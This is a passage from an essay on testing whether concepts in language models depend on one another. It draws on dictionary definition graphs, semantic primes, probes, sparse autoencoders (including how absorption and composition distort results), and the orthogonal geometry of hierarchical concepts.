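|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 2,009 (90%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 1,786 (77%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 7,977 (73%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 6,392 (65%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

The Kernel is about a tenth of each dictionary, and the Core is about three quarters of the Kernel. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues round the size of the minimum grounding set to 1% of the dictionary. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the smallest grounding set, and for the two large dictionaries the researchers found only a set close to the smallest.

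About nine in ten words lie outside the Kernel, and their definitions form layers without loops, up to 14 levels of them in Merriam-Webster. The Core, at the centre, is almost entirely a single mutually dependent cluster. It makes up 6% to 9% of all the words, so by the share of words in the largest cluster, these dictionaries are much closer to strict layers than to holism. But the cluster contains several thousand words, which makes it much larger than the small circle that local holists have in mind.

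The arrows inside the Core are sparse, however. In an earlier version of the Cambridge graph, Picard and colleagues counted 1,453 words in the Core and 16,871 arrows between them. On average, a word's definition uses about 12 of the other words in the Core, or less than 1% of them. Chains of definitions connect every word in the Core to every other, but if dependence fades along a chain, most pairs may hardly affect each other.

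Some loops are also unavoidable. A dictionary has finitely many words and defines each using others, so anyone who keeps looking up the words in definitions must eventually come back to one they have already seen. Even if "good" were a basic concept that depended on nothing, the dictionary would still have to define it, perhaps as "not bad". The existence of a Core is therefore no evidence that any meanings depend on each other. Its size is more informative, because a dictionary could have only tiny loops, as the one with 14 words does.

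The numbers depend on how researchers prepare the dictionary. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013) reported a minimum grounding set of 2,254 words for Longman, five times the later figure. Both analyses leave out grammatical and logical words, so neither could find a Core consisting of "no" and "not". They also keep only the first meaning of each word, which can produce wrong arrows. Blondin Massé and colleagues give the example of "dominant", defined as "the fifth note of a musical scale of eight notes". Longman lists 16 meanings of "scale", and the musical one isn't the most common, so the arrow to "dominant" would come from the wrong "scale".

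Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding*, tried to solve this problem with a neural network that converts sentences into graphs of numbered meanings. The network distinguishes, for example, "admonish" meaning to warn from "admonish" meaning to scold. Across eight dictionaries, the new graphs had larger Kernels, which Goulet and colleagues take as a sign that the graphs capture more of the relations between meanings. But the researchers also had to discard more definitions than before, mostly because the network had given different words the same label. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference in Kernel size comes from the dictionaries and how much comes from the conversion.

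### Fodor's objections to definitions

Fodor's first objection is that hardly any definitions succeed. Molecularists explain "kill" as "cause to die". But if a gunman shoots a man on Saturday and the man dies on Sunday, the gunman caused him to die on Sunday by shooting him on Saturday, yet it sounds wrong to say that he killed him on Sunday by shooting him on Saturday. Similarly, "paint" doesn't mean "cover with paint", because an explosion at a paint factory could cover the bystanders with paint without painting them.

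These examples show that the definitions are inexact, but a tester doesn't need exact ones. "Kill" may depend on "die" even if nobody can say what else killing involves, just as "red" may depend on "colour" though nobody can say what to add to "colour" to get "red". Blondin Massé and colleagues accept that definitions rarely give necessary and sufficient conditions, and require only that a definition let most people use the word correctly most of the time.

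This reply does not answer Fodor's stronger claim that having one concept never requires having another. But if he is right, removing "die" from a model should harm "kill" no more than a matched control does. A researcher can therefore use dictionary definitions to draw up the candidate order without assuming that Fodor is wrong.

His second objection is that there is little psychological evidence that people use definitions. If people replaced "bachelor" with "man who is not married" whenever they heard it, sentences with "bachelor" should be as hard to process as sentences with an explicit "not". Fodor and his colleagues reported that the "bachelor" sentences are easier. Molecularists have a reply, but the objection still matters for testing. If a model has learned to use "bachelor" without relying on "marry", an experiment won't find the dependence that the dictionary definition implies.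 That would count against the dictionary as a guide to this model, but the model's concepts might still follow some other order.

### Kinds and basic meanings

A taxonomy avoids the circular definitions found in dictionaries, because if dogs are a kind of animal, animals can't be a kind of dog. Researchers have already compared one existing taxonomy, WordNet, with how models represent categories. WordNet and dictionaries often both treat the broader concept as the base concept, because many definitions name a broader kind and then say what sets the thing apart, as in Aristotle's definition of man as a rational animal.

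But a taxonomy doesn't connect "red" with "apple" or "die" with "kill". It also includes facts that people learned long after they had the words, such as that whales are mammals. Many of its entries are obscure too. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert told Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues that nearly half the words in WordNet and Merriam-Webster are chemical or biological terms, including types of plants and animals. Many of these may be too rare in a model's training data for the model to have a concept worth testing.

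*From Tokens to Lattices* (2025) studies how such an order arises in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. It uses formal concept analysis, in which a concept is a group of objects together with the attributes they share. Objects that fly and lay eggs are a subset of objects that lay eggs, so the first concept comes below the second. This gives a partial order, but it ranks concepts by breadth, not by dependence.

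Semantic primitives would give the order a definite lowest level. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that people can explain every word using 65 basic meanings, or "primes", that have no simpler explanation and that every language can express. Her list includes "good", "bad", "not", "know", "want" and "die". Researchers have used the approach she founded to study more than 30 languages, according to Griffith University's *Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM)*.

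If "good" and "bad" are both primes, as in the list, neither should depend on the other. In the dictionary of 14 words, however, they are in a loop, so each depends on the other. Disturbing "good" in a model and testing whether "bad" is affected would help to decide between the list and the dictionary.

Sixty-five meanings are probably not enough. *Semantic primitives*, an encyclopedia article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), tries to define "sugar" as a kind of small thing that people can do something with, and that makes them feel something good when they eat it. That definition would fit a strawberry too, and it uses "eat", which isn't on the list. The article also quotes the linguist Jean Aitchison, who says that nobody agrees what the primitives are and nobody has been able to find them. Wierzbicka's list began with 14 primes in 1972.

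In practice, her followers also use "semantic molecules", words that aren't primes but are simpler than the word they help to explain. A tester could treat these as a middle level between the primes and everything else. In *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) had language models write explanations of this kind. They scored each explanation's vocabulary as 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words. An explanation of 20 words with 12 primes and 3 molecules would score 4.5, since grammatical words count only towards the total. GPT-4o's explanation of "rough" used "contact" and "points", which aren't primes, and came closer to explaining "pointy". Baartmans and colleagues also trained much smaller models for the task, and these did better than GPT-4o overall.

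Writing with primes doesn't show that a model relies on them when it uses a word. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It reports finding the primes inside four models with between one and nine billion parameters. In one model, a direction based on a prime controlled emotion about three times as strongly as the best direction based on appraisals (judgements about a situation, such as whether it is threatening). This suggests that the primes can influence how the model handles emotion. To show that its emotion concepts depend on the primes, researchers would have to remove the primes and see whether those concepts fail.

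### Invented concepts and the model's own definitions

With invented concepts, the researcher decides the order. They could tell a model that a "torvel" is a container that floats and a "quenip" is a torvel with a lid. "Quenip" then depends on "torvel" by definition, and the model has no earlier associations with either word. A test that fails to find this dependence is probably a bad test, so invented concepts are useful for checking a method before applying it to "fruit" and "apple". However, the model might store "quenip" directly as "floating container with a lid", without relying on "torvel". Success with invented concepts also wouldn't show that "apple", which the model learned from many ordinary sentences, depends on "fruit" in the same way.

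A model's existing knowledge can also interfere. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes an experiment in which LLaMA3-70B had to name a concept from its description. When the prompt contained a misleading answer, the model at first repeated it, then gradually switched to the proper word as the researchers added correct examples for other concepts. If an invented concept closely resembles a familiar one, a model may likewise gradually revert to the familiar meaning.

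One advantage of having the model write the definitions is that they come from the system under test. Picard, Lord and colleagues devised an online game for people that would also work with a model. The player defines a word, then the words in that definition, and continues until every word has a definition. One player who started from "walk" finished with only 37 words. But starting from a single word is a poor way to find layers, because every other word enters the game by being used in a definition, which leaves little to remove afterwards. In the game dictionaries that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues analysed, the Kernel contained more than 90% of the words. It would be better to ask the model to define every word on a fixed list.

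Nobody seems to have published such a graph of a language model's own definitions yet. The nearest recent work is *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026), in which a model lists, in order, the concepts needed for a classification task, such as judging a restaurant review, and names the earlier concepts that each one depends on. Since a concept can only depend on earlier ones, the graph can't contain a loop, so the absence of loops is uninformative. The researchers then had the model apply the concepts to sample texts and dropped any link between two concepts that were unrelated once the text was taken into account, which removed a substantial share of the links.

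A model's answers about which concepts depend on which may not match how it applies those concepts. Its training data includes dictionaries, so it may be able to reproduce a definition that plays no part in how it uses the word. A researcher can use the model's definitions to propose an order, but shouldn't also count them as evidence for it.

### Choosing the pairs

Removing one concept may harm another for reasons other than dependence, and a good choice of pairs can rule out many of them. The most obvious is word frequency. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that words in the Core are more common than other words and that people learn them earlier. If removing "fruit" harms "apple", the reason may only be that the model uses "fruit" in so many contexts. For each base concept, the researcher should therefore also remove an unrelated concept whose word is about equally common. The researcher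 should also include pairs whose base concept has the rarer word, such as "edible" and "fruit", because frequency and the proposed order then lead to different predictions.

The words for a pair of concepts shouldn't share parts. A model may build "greenhouse" from the same token as "green", so removing "green" could damage "greenhouse" although a greenhouse needn't be green. "Apple" and "pineapple" are a bad pair for the same reason. Words with several common meanings, such as "light", are also best avoided unless the test questions make the meaning clear.

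The list needs pairs for which the researcher predicts no dependence. Some, such as "apple" and "mortgage", should be unrelated. Others, such as "salt" and "pepper", should often occur together without either defining the other. If removing "salt" harms "pepper" as much as removing "fruit" harms "apple", the test may be detecting association instead of dependence.

The researcher should also test every pair in reverse, because equal damage in both directions would suggest mutual dependence or mere association, neither of which would support the proposed order. For pairs such as "good" and "bad", where the sources disagree, the researcher should record each source's prediction before testing.

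## Finding the concepts inside the model

Before researchers can remove "fruit" from a model and see what happens to "apple", they have to find a direction for "fruit" in the model's activations. A probe finds a direction for one concept they have chosen, while a sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions, and they then have to work out what each one represents. Errors in either tool can hide real dependences between concepts or produce false ones.

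### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. To build one for "fruit", a researcher collects the model's activation vector h for each of a few thousand passages and labels each passage as about fruit or not. They fit a direction v and a number b so that h·v + b is positive for the fruit passages and negative for the others, then check the result on held-out passages.

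The choice of passages determines what the probe detects. If the researcher contrasts passages about apples and pears with passages about hammers and mortgages, a direction for "food" will separate the two groups just as well as a direction for "fruit". If the probe finds the "food" direction, removing it would also damage the model's handling of "bread", and the researcher might wrongly conclude that "bread" depends on "fruit". Adding passages about bread and cheese to the second group makes this mistake less likely.

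Even an accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) mention in *A is for Absorption*. The diagonal of the dependence matrix helps to detect this, because removing a fruit direction that the model doesn't use won't harm its answers about fruit.

A probe suits a dependence test in which the researcher already has a list of concepts, because it gives one direction for each concept. An autoencoder needs no labelled passages and can find concepts that nobody thought to list, so it is useful for exploring what else the model represents when it processes a word such as "apple".

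### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns an activation h into a longer list f, in which most numbers are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In slightly simplified notation, the equations that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* are

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c.

E and V are tables of numbers, b and c are lists of numbers, and the autoencoder learns all four in training. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of V are directions v₁, v₂, …, so the second equation means ĥ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + c. A feature is one of these directions, and it "fires" on a token when its number in f is above zero.

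Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with enough features could copy every number in h into f and back, which would be perfectly accurate but uninformative. The penalty favours rebuilding each activation from a few features, and researchers hope those few will correspond to concepts. Some designs instead limit how many features can be active, which has much the same effect.

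But neither term measures whether a feature corresponds to a concept. If the autoencoder can rebuild the same activations with fewer features by splitting concepts in strange ways, training will push it to do so.

### How absorption hides dependence

Absorption occurs when a narrower feature fires in place of a broader one on some of the broader feature's examples. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature fired instead.

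A simplified example shows why this happens. Let u be the model's direction for women's names and w its direction for "Lily", both of length 1 and at right angles, so u·w = 0. If we leave out everything else, the activation for "Mary" is u and for "Lily" is u + w.

| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "women's names" feature | u | u |
| Direction of the "Lily" feature | w | u + w |
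| Features that fire on "Mary" | women's names | women's names |
| Features that fire on "Lily" | women's names and Lily | Lily only |
| Sum of feature values on "Lily" | 2 | 1 |
| What remains of "Lily" after removing the "women's names" feature | w | u + w |

After absorption, the autoencoder computes the value of the "women's names" feature from h·(u − w) instead of h·u. For "Mary" the result is still 1, but for "Lily" it is (u + w)·(u − w) = 1 − 1 = 0. The autoencoder rebuilds both activations exactly with or without absorption, so the two versions differ only in the penalty, which absorption lowers. Chanin and colleagues prove this for any such pair. If 5% of tokens are "Lily" and another 20% are other women's names, the average sum of the feature values falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Many autoencoders keep their directions at length 1, so the "Lily" feature would have to fire at about 1.41,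 which is still less than the total of 2 before absorption.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model's use of "Lily" depends on "women's names". They set the "women's names" feature to zero and check whether the model still continues a story about Lily with "she". The feature was already at zero, so the model still writes "she". The researcher records no dependence, even if the model relies entirely on u to choose the pronoun.

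The reverse test is misleading too. Removing the "Lily" feature removes both u and w, so the model may no longer treat Lily as a woman. If some of the questions about women's names mention Lily, "women's names" will seem to depend on "Lily", although the dependence runs the other way.

Absorption is most likely in the pairs where a researcher would predict dependence, such as apple and fruit, because it occurs when one concept rarely appears without another. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. A weaker form appeared even when the narrower feature occurred without the broader one 5% of the time.

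They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, using its ability to name a word's first letter. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is clear. One feature seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it didn't fire on the word "short", although a probe for the letter S correctly identified its first letter. Another feature fired instead, one that responds to various spellings of "short". Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main feature's was, but the feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" to the activation.

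Removing this "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model's answer depended on the letter information in the "short" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer features active at a time. They think their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature doesn't fire at all and a single other feature clearly takes over. Their method also can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token.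 These rates are for spelling, as when a feature for "short" absorbs "starts with S", and may be higher or lower for concepts like "apple" and "fruit".

### How composition creates false dependence

Leask and colleagues describe a different problem, composition, using the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, so that "blue" and "square" both fire on a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, so that only "blue square" fires. Composition reduces the penalty in the same way as absorption, but it doesn't require one concept to imply the other, since a square need not be blue.

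If a researcher removes "blue" using the six-feature autoencoder, the model should still recognise the square. The nine-feature autoencoder has no separate "blue" feature, so the researcher might instead remove all three features that fire on blue things. But this would also remove information about the shapes of those things. The model would then fail questions about the shape of a blue square, so composition would make "square" seem to depend on "blue" even if it doesn't. Absorption can cause the opposite error by hiding a real dependence.

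Leask and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders simply give more detail by comparing eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B. They inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the rebuilt activations, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. Other features made the rebuilt activations worse because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder already captured.

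Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first one, to see whether those features had parts. The feature for "Einstein" broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given a description of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions.

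Such a breakdown is not a list of what "Einstein" depends on. For example, the parts of the feature for the Android operating system include Californian cities, presumably because Google is based in one, but nobody needs to know that to understand "Android". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete list of features that can't be divided further, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. This advice is risky for a dependence test, because the researcher could end up choosing the size that gives the expected result.

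### Autoencoders designed for hierarchies

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training to discourage absorption. Their Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested autoencoders of increasing size. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to rebuild the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the errors at each size.

Suppose "women's names" is among the first 2,048 features and "Lily" isn't. If "women's names" doesn't fire on "Lily", the smallest autoencoder can't rebuild any of u + w, and its squared error is 2. If it fires, only w is missing and the error is 1. Not firing now increases the error, so the broader feature tends to keep firing.

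They compared this design with a standard one on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 features active per token in both. The absorption rate, again measured with first letters, fell from 0.49 to 0.05. The standard autoencoder spread each letter over three features on average, while the Matryoshka one used only one. But the rebuilt activations captured 70% of the variation in the originals, down from 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka autoencoder was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, which a dependence test requires.

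*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method still doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. The training method itself pushes general features into the first group, so the order of the feature groups is not evidence that the model's concepts form levels.

Other researchers build the hierarchy in more directly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a top-level feature for a concept such as "dog" and a separate small set of features for the breeds. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones left over.

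Researchers often identify a broader and a narrower feature by checking that the narrower one fires only when the broader one does. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives evidence that two features can pass this test even when their meanings are unrelated. For example, a feature that fires on nearly everything would count as broader than almost any other. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the two features to work together in rebuilding the activation. Even if a pair passes both tests, researchers still need to test whether either concept depends on the other, because the pair may only be a broader concept and a narrower one.

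Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something closer to the opposite of the "Lily" case, in which features for "apple", "banana" and "pear" disappear into a single "fruit" feature. They calculate when this is the cheaper solution, using a penalty of λ for each feature that fires. If k members of the family occur together, separate features cost kλ. One shared feature costs λ, plus an error of α² for each member, where α is the size of what the shared direction misses. So sharing is cheaper when

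λ > α²k/(k − 1).

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five, so a weaker penalty is enough to favor sharing when more members occur together. A researcher who removed this "fruit" feature would also remove much of "apple", and would overestimate how much "apple" depends on "fruit". Zhang and colleagues' method for checking the prediction in real autoencoders compares families of words from WordNet with families whose members are shuffled at random.

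### Whether features are parts of meanings

Grindrod previously argued, with Porter and Hansen, that language models capture a word's meaning through its similarity to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers a rival view, that a model builds each word's meaning from a stock of features. The model might represent "king" as a combination of "masculine", "royal" and "leader", and its closeness to "queen" would merely result from that combination. If models work this way, that might seem to refute holism without experiments on dependence.

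Grindrod uses an analogy to answer an obvious argument for the rival view, that features must be parts of activations because an autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding features together. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and many words could be rebuilt from a shared stock of them. But a strip of ink isn't part of a word's meaning. The reply works, because rebuilding activations from features doesn't show that the features have anything to do with meaning. Showing that requires further evidence, such as what the model does when someone strengthens or removes a feature.

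Grindrod then looks at actual features. He chooses a favourable example, the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick* ("Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth"), as processed by a single-layer model. Only four features contribute noticeably, and they represent forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. Most of the contribution comes from the first, which is simply a feature for the word itself. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma-2-2B includes ones for salt, roofs, legal citations, aviation regulations and a keyword used in computer code. Another 25 from a Matryoshka autoencoder look no more basic, and include ones for forms of "to be" and database operations.

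These samples make it implausible that autoencoder features are a small set of basic meanings like Wierzbicka's primes. They show less about the model itself, because absorption and composition would produce oddly specific features even in a model that did build its meanings from basic parts. Grindrod recognises that sparsity is a poor guide to meaning, and notes that some autoencoders have up to 34 million features. An autoencoder that large can give every word its own feature without having to capture what words have in common. Grindrod doesn't rely on Leask and colleagues' results, because he takes them to concern only two autoencoders. Leask and colleagues compared ten, though for only two models.

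Grindrod also revives an objection of Fodor's. If "red" consists of "colour" plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning by itself. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already seems to guarantee that a thing is coloured, which makes the "colour" part redundant. Features also come in degrees, and it is hard to say what a "king" with half the usual amount of "royal" would mean. Grindrod leaves both puzzles open. They count against the idea that "red" contains "colour" as a part, but not against the claim that "red" depends on "colour", since a concept can require another without being built from it.

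For the same reason, Grindrod's case against treating features as parts of meanings doesn't support holism over molecularism. A molecularist can agree that features aren't parts of word meanings and still hold that each word's meaning depends on a few other words. His holism is still the weaker kind from his work with Porter and Hansen, on which relations among words help determine what they mean. A language whose words formed layers could arguably fit this view, although changing one meaning in it would leave most of the others unchanged.

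Grindrod's last step is to add features to the network of similarities among words. He thinks this works only if the features are countable, because a network can't have a node for every point in a continuous space. The difficulty is that there is always another direction between any two. He replies that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning".

Identifying a word's meaning by its nearest neighbours, as Grindrod and his colleagues proposed, requires gaps between meanings, which countability doesn't guarantee. Fractions are countable, but no fraction has a nearest neighbour, because there is always another fraction between any two. Grindrod's example supports gaps, but there are meaningful colours between "red" and "orange". He accepts that some meanings may be continuous, so part of the network may need a different treatment. If his argument succeeds, it shows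 that holism is compatible with discovering features, but it gives no new reason to think holism is true.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take a more favorable view of features in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a model has a basic kind of conceptual understanding when one feature brings together the many ways something can appear. Their main example is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It fires on the bridge's name and descriptions of it in several languages, and on pictures of it. Its strongest activations are all for this bridge, and when the researchers amplified the feature, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects.

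This is much better evidence than the ability to rebuild activations, and it doesn't really conflict with Grindrod's argument. A feature can represent the Golden Gate Bridge without being part of any other word's meaning, and Grindrod ends by treating features as meaningful units alongside words. But the evidence doesn't show whether the model could keep this concept if it lost "bridge" or "San Francisco".

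Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the model first forms concepts and then connects them into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. A holist would object that these connections partly determine what the concepts are. Finding separate features can't settle this disagreement, because the autoencoder produces a list of separate directions whether or not the concepts depend on each other. Similarly, Grindrod says that the method suggests atomism because the resulting list gives no relations between its entries.

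There are also more general doubts about treating features as the units of a model's thinking. First, there may be no fact about which concepts are simple. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of all the breeds, and which one the researcher finds will depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. Second, a model may not need a separate direction for everything it can do. Most English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus" without having learned a rule about adjective order. Similarly, a model might treat apples, pears and plums correctly in every context through many small learned patterns, with no single direction for "fruit". Failing to find such a direction would therefore not show that "apple" is independent of "fruit".

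A feature's label can also be wrong. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, but a dependence test is about how later layers use the feature. A feature that fires most strongly on apple pie recipes might, in most sentences, just mark a noun as food. Some features may also do something that has no name in English, such as counting the brackets that are still open. Researchers can still use features in experiments if they check what removing each one does.

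### Checking a feature before removing it

The most important check is whether the feature fires on every instance of the concept. For "fruit", a researcher could take 40 kinds of fruit and put each into ten different sentences. If the feature fires on 36 kinds but never on apples, removing it can't show whether "apple" depends on "fruit". An average over all 400 sentences would hide this problem, because the feature would still fire on about 90% of them. The researcher should therefore report the results for each word separately, especially for the words whose dependence they plan to test.

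A probe for "fruit" shows whether the missing information is elsewhere in the activation. If the probe detects fruit in the "apple" sentences and the feature doesn't fire, the researcher can look for another feature that carries part of the probe's direction, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". The researcher can then remove just that part, or use the probe's direction for the whole experiment. Probes are often more reliable at detecting a concept. None of the published Gemma autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as a probe did.

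The researcher should also repeat the experiment with autoencoders of several sizes, including a Matryoshka autoencoder, and choose them before seeing any results. If D("fruit", "apple") is close to 0.5 with all of them, the result probably doesn't come from how one autoencoder divided up the concepts. If it is 0.5 with 4,000 features and 0.02 with 65,000, absorption is a likely explanation, which the researcher can confirm or rule out by checking whether the larger autoencoder's "fruit" feature fires on "apple".

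Sometimes the feature fires on "apple" as it should, but removing it does no harm while removing the probe's direction does. The probe may have picked up something broader than "fruit", such as "food". Or some of the information about fruit may lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. This part made up more than a quarter of the variation in both autoencoders that Bussmann and colleagues compared. Researchers often add it back so that the autoencoder's errors don't disturb the model, and any information about fruit it contains then remains after the feature is removed. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher can train a new probe on the "fruit" passages after removing the feature and see whether it still distinguishes fruit from other food.

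## Reading category hierarchies from the geometry of representations

Probes and autoencoders find directions for separate concepts, and the angles between those directions may also carry information. If a model represents mammals as a kind of animal, its vector for "mammal" might be related to its vector for "animal" in the same way that its vector for "dog" is related to its vector for "mammal". Researchers could then infer a taxonomy from the vectors' positions and compare it with WordNet.

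### Broader and narrower concepts at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, claim that the vector that distinguishes a narrower concept from a broader one is orthogonal (at right angles) to the broader concept's vector. They study the model's last step, which turns the final activation h into a prediction. Each token y has an unembedding vector g(y), which is a fixed list of numbers. The model gives each token a score, h·g(y), and a probability proportional to exp(h·g(y)).

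Park and colleagues define a hierarchy by sets of words. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". A concept is subordinate to another if every word in its set also belongs to the other's set. This definition makes "mammal" narrower than "animal" but doesn't determine whether either concept depends on the other.

They also set a strict condition for a vector to represent a concept. Adding the vector for "animal" to h must make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one kind of animal and another. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and, say, "mammal". If vectors that meet this condition exist, Park and colleagues prove that

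ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0,

where ℓ(animal) is the vector for "animal".

In two dimensions, suppose that ℓ(animal) is (2, 0), ℓ(mammal) is (2, 1) and ℓ(bird) is (2, −1). Subtracting ℓ(animal) from ℓ(mammal) gives (0, 1), whose dot product with ℓ(animal) is zero. Let the unembedding vectors be (2, 1) for "dog", (2, −1) for "parrot" and (0, 0) for "mortgage". Adding ℓ(animal) to h raises the scores of "dog" and "parrot" by 4 each and leaves the score of "mortgage" unchanged. Both animals become e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to "mortgage", but the odds between them stay the same. Adding (0, 1) instead raises the score of "dog" by 1 and lowers that of "parrot" by 1, which favours mammals over birds.

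The same holds further down the taxonomy. The step from "mammal" to "dog" should be orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, an older model than the Gemma-2-2B used in the autoencoder studies. They took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and checked it on the other 30%. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0. They got similar results with LLaMA-3-8B.

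They then added the vector for a broad contrast, such as "plant" to "animal", and calculated how the odds between words changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds across pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Narrower contrast | Effect on the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
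| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The vector for "animal" has almost no average effect on the odds between mammals and reptiles, but the standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often shift by a factor of three or more, in either direction.

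This intervention is also weaker than it sounds, because the change in log odds equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, whatever the input text. The results describe the same geometry in another way, so they don't show how the model processes a sentence about animals.

### What survives the controls

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same right angles turn up almost everywhere. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects, and found similar orthogonality. They also found it in an untrained model, whose unembedding vectors are random numbers, and for joy and sadness, which they think should point in opposite directions. The emotions are weaker evidence against Park and colleagues' theory than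 the other two cases, because sadness is a kind of emotion and so the theory applies to it.

Golechha and colleagues trace the effect to a step called whitening. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues rescale the space so that the unembedding vectors spread out equally in every direction. This pushes the vectors of different tokens towards right angles. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, the token vectors could all be exactly orthogonal, and the theorem would hold for any categories.

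Golechha and colleagues take six tokens, a to f, and call the first three "bleggs" and the others "rubes". One kind of blegg, the "lant", contains only a. If the vector for "blegg" is the average of its tokens' vectors, its first three coordinates are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the rest are zero. The vector for "lant" begins (1, 0, 0), so the difference between the two begins (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The dot product of this difference with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so "lant" passes the test for being a kind of "blegg", although both words are invented and the tokens have nothing in common. (Golechha and colleagues print the sum instead of the average, for which the dot product is not zero.)

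Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. But random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

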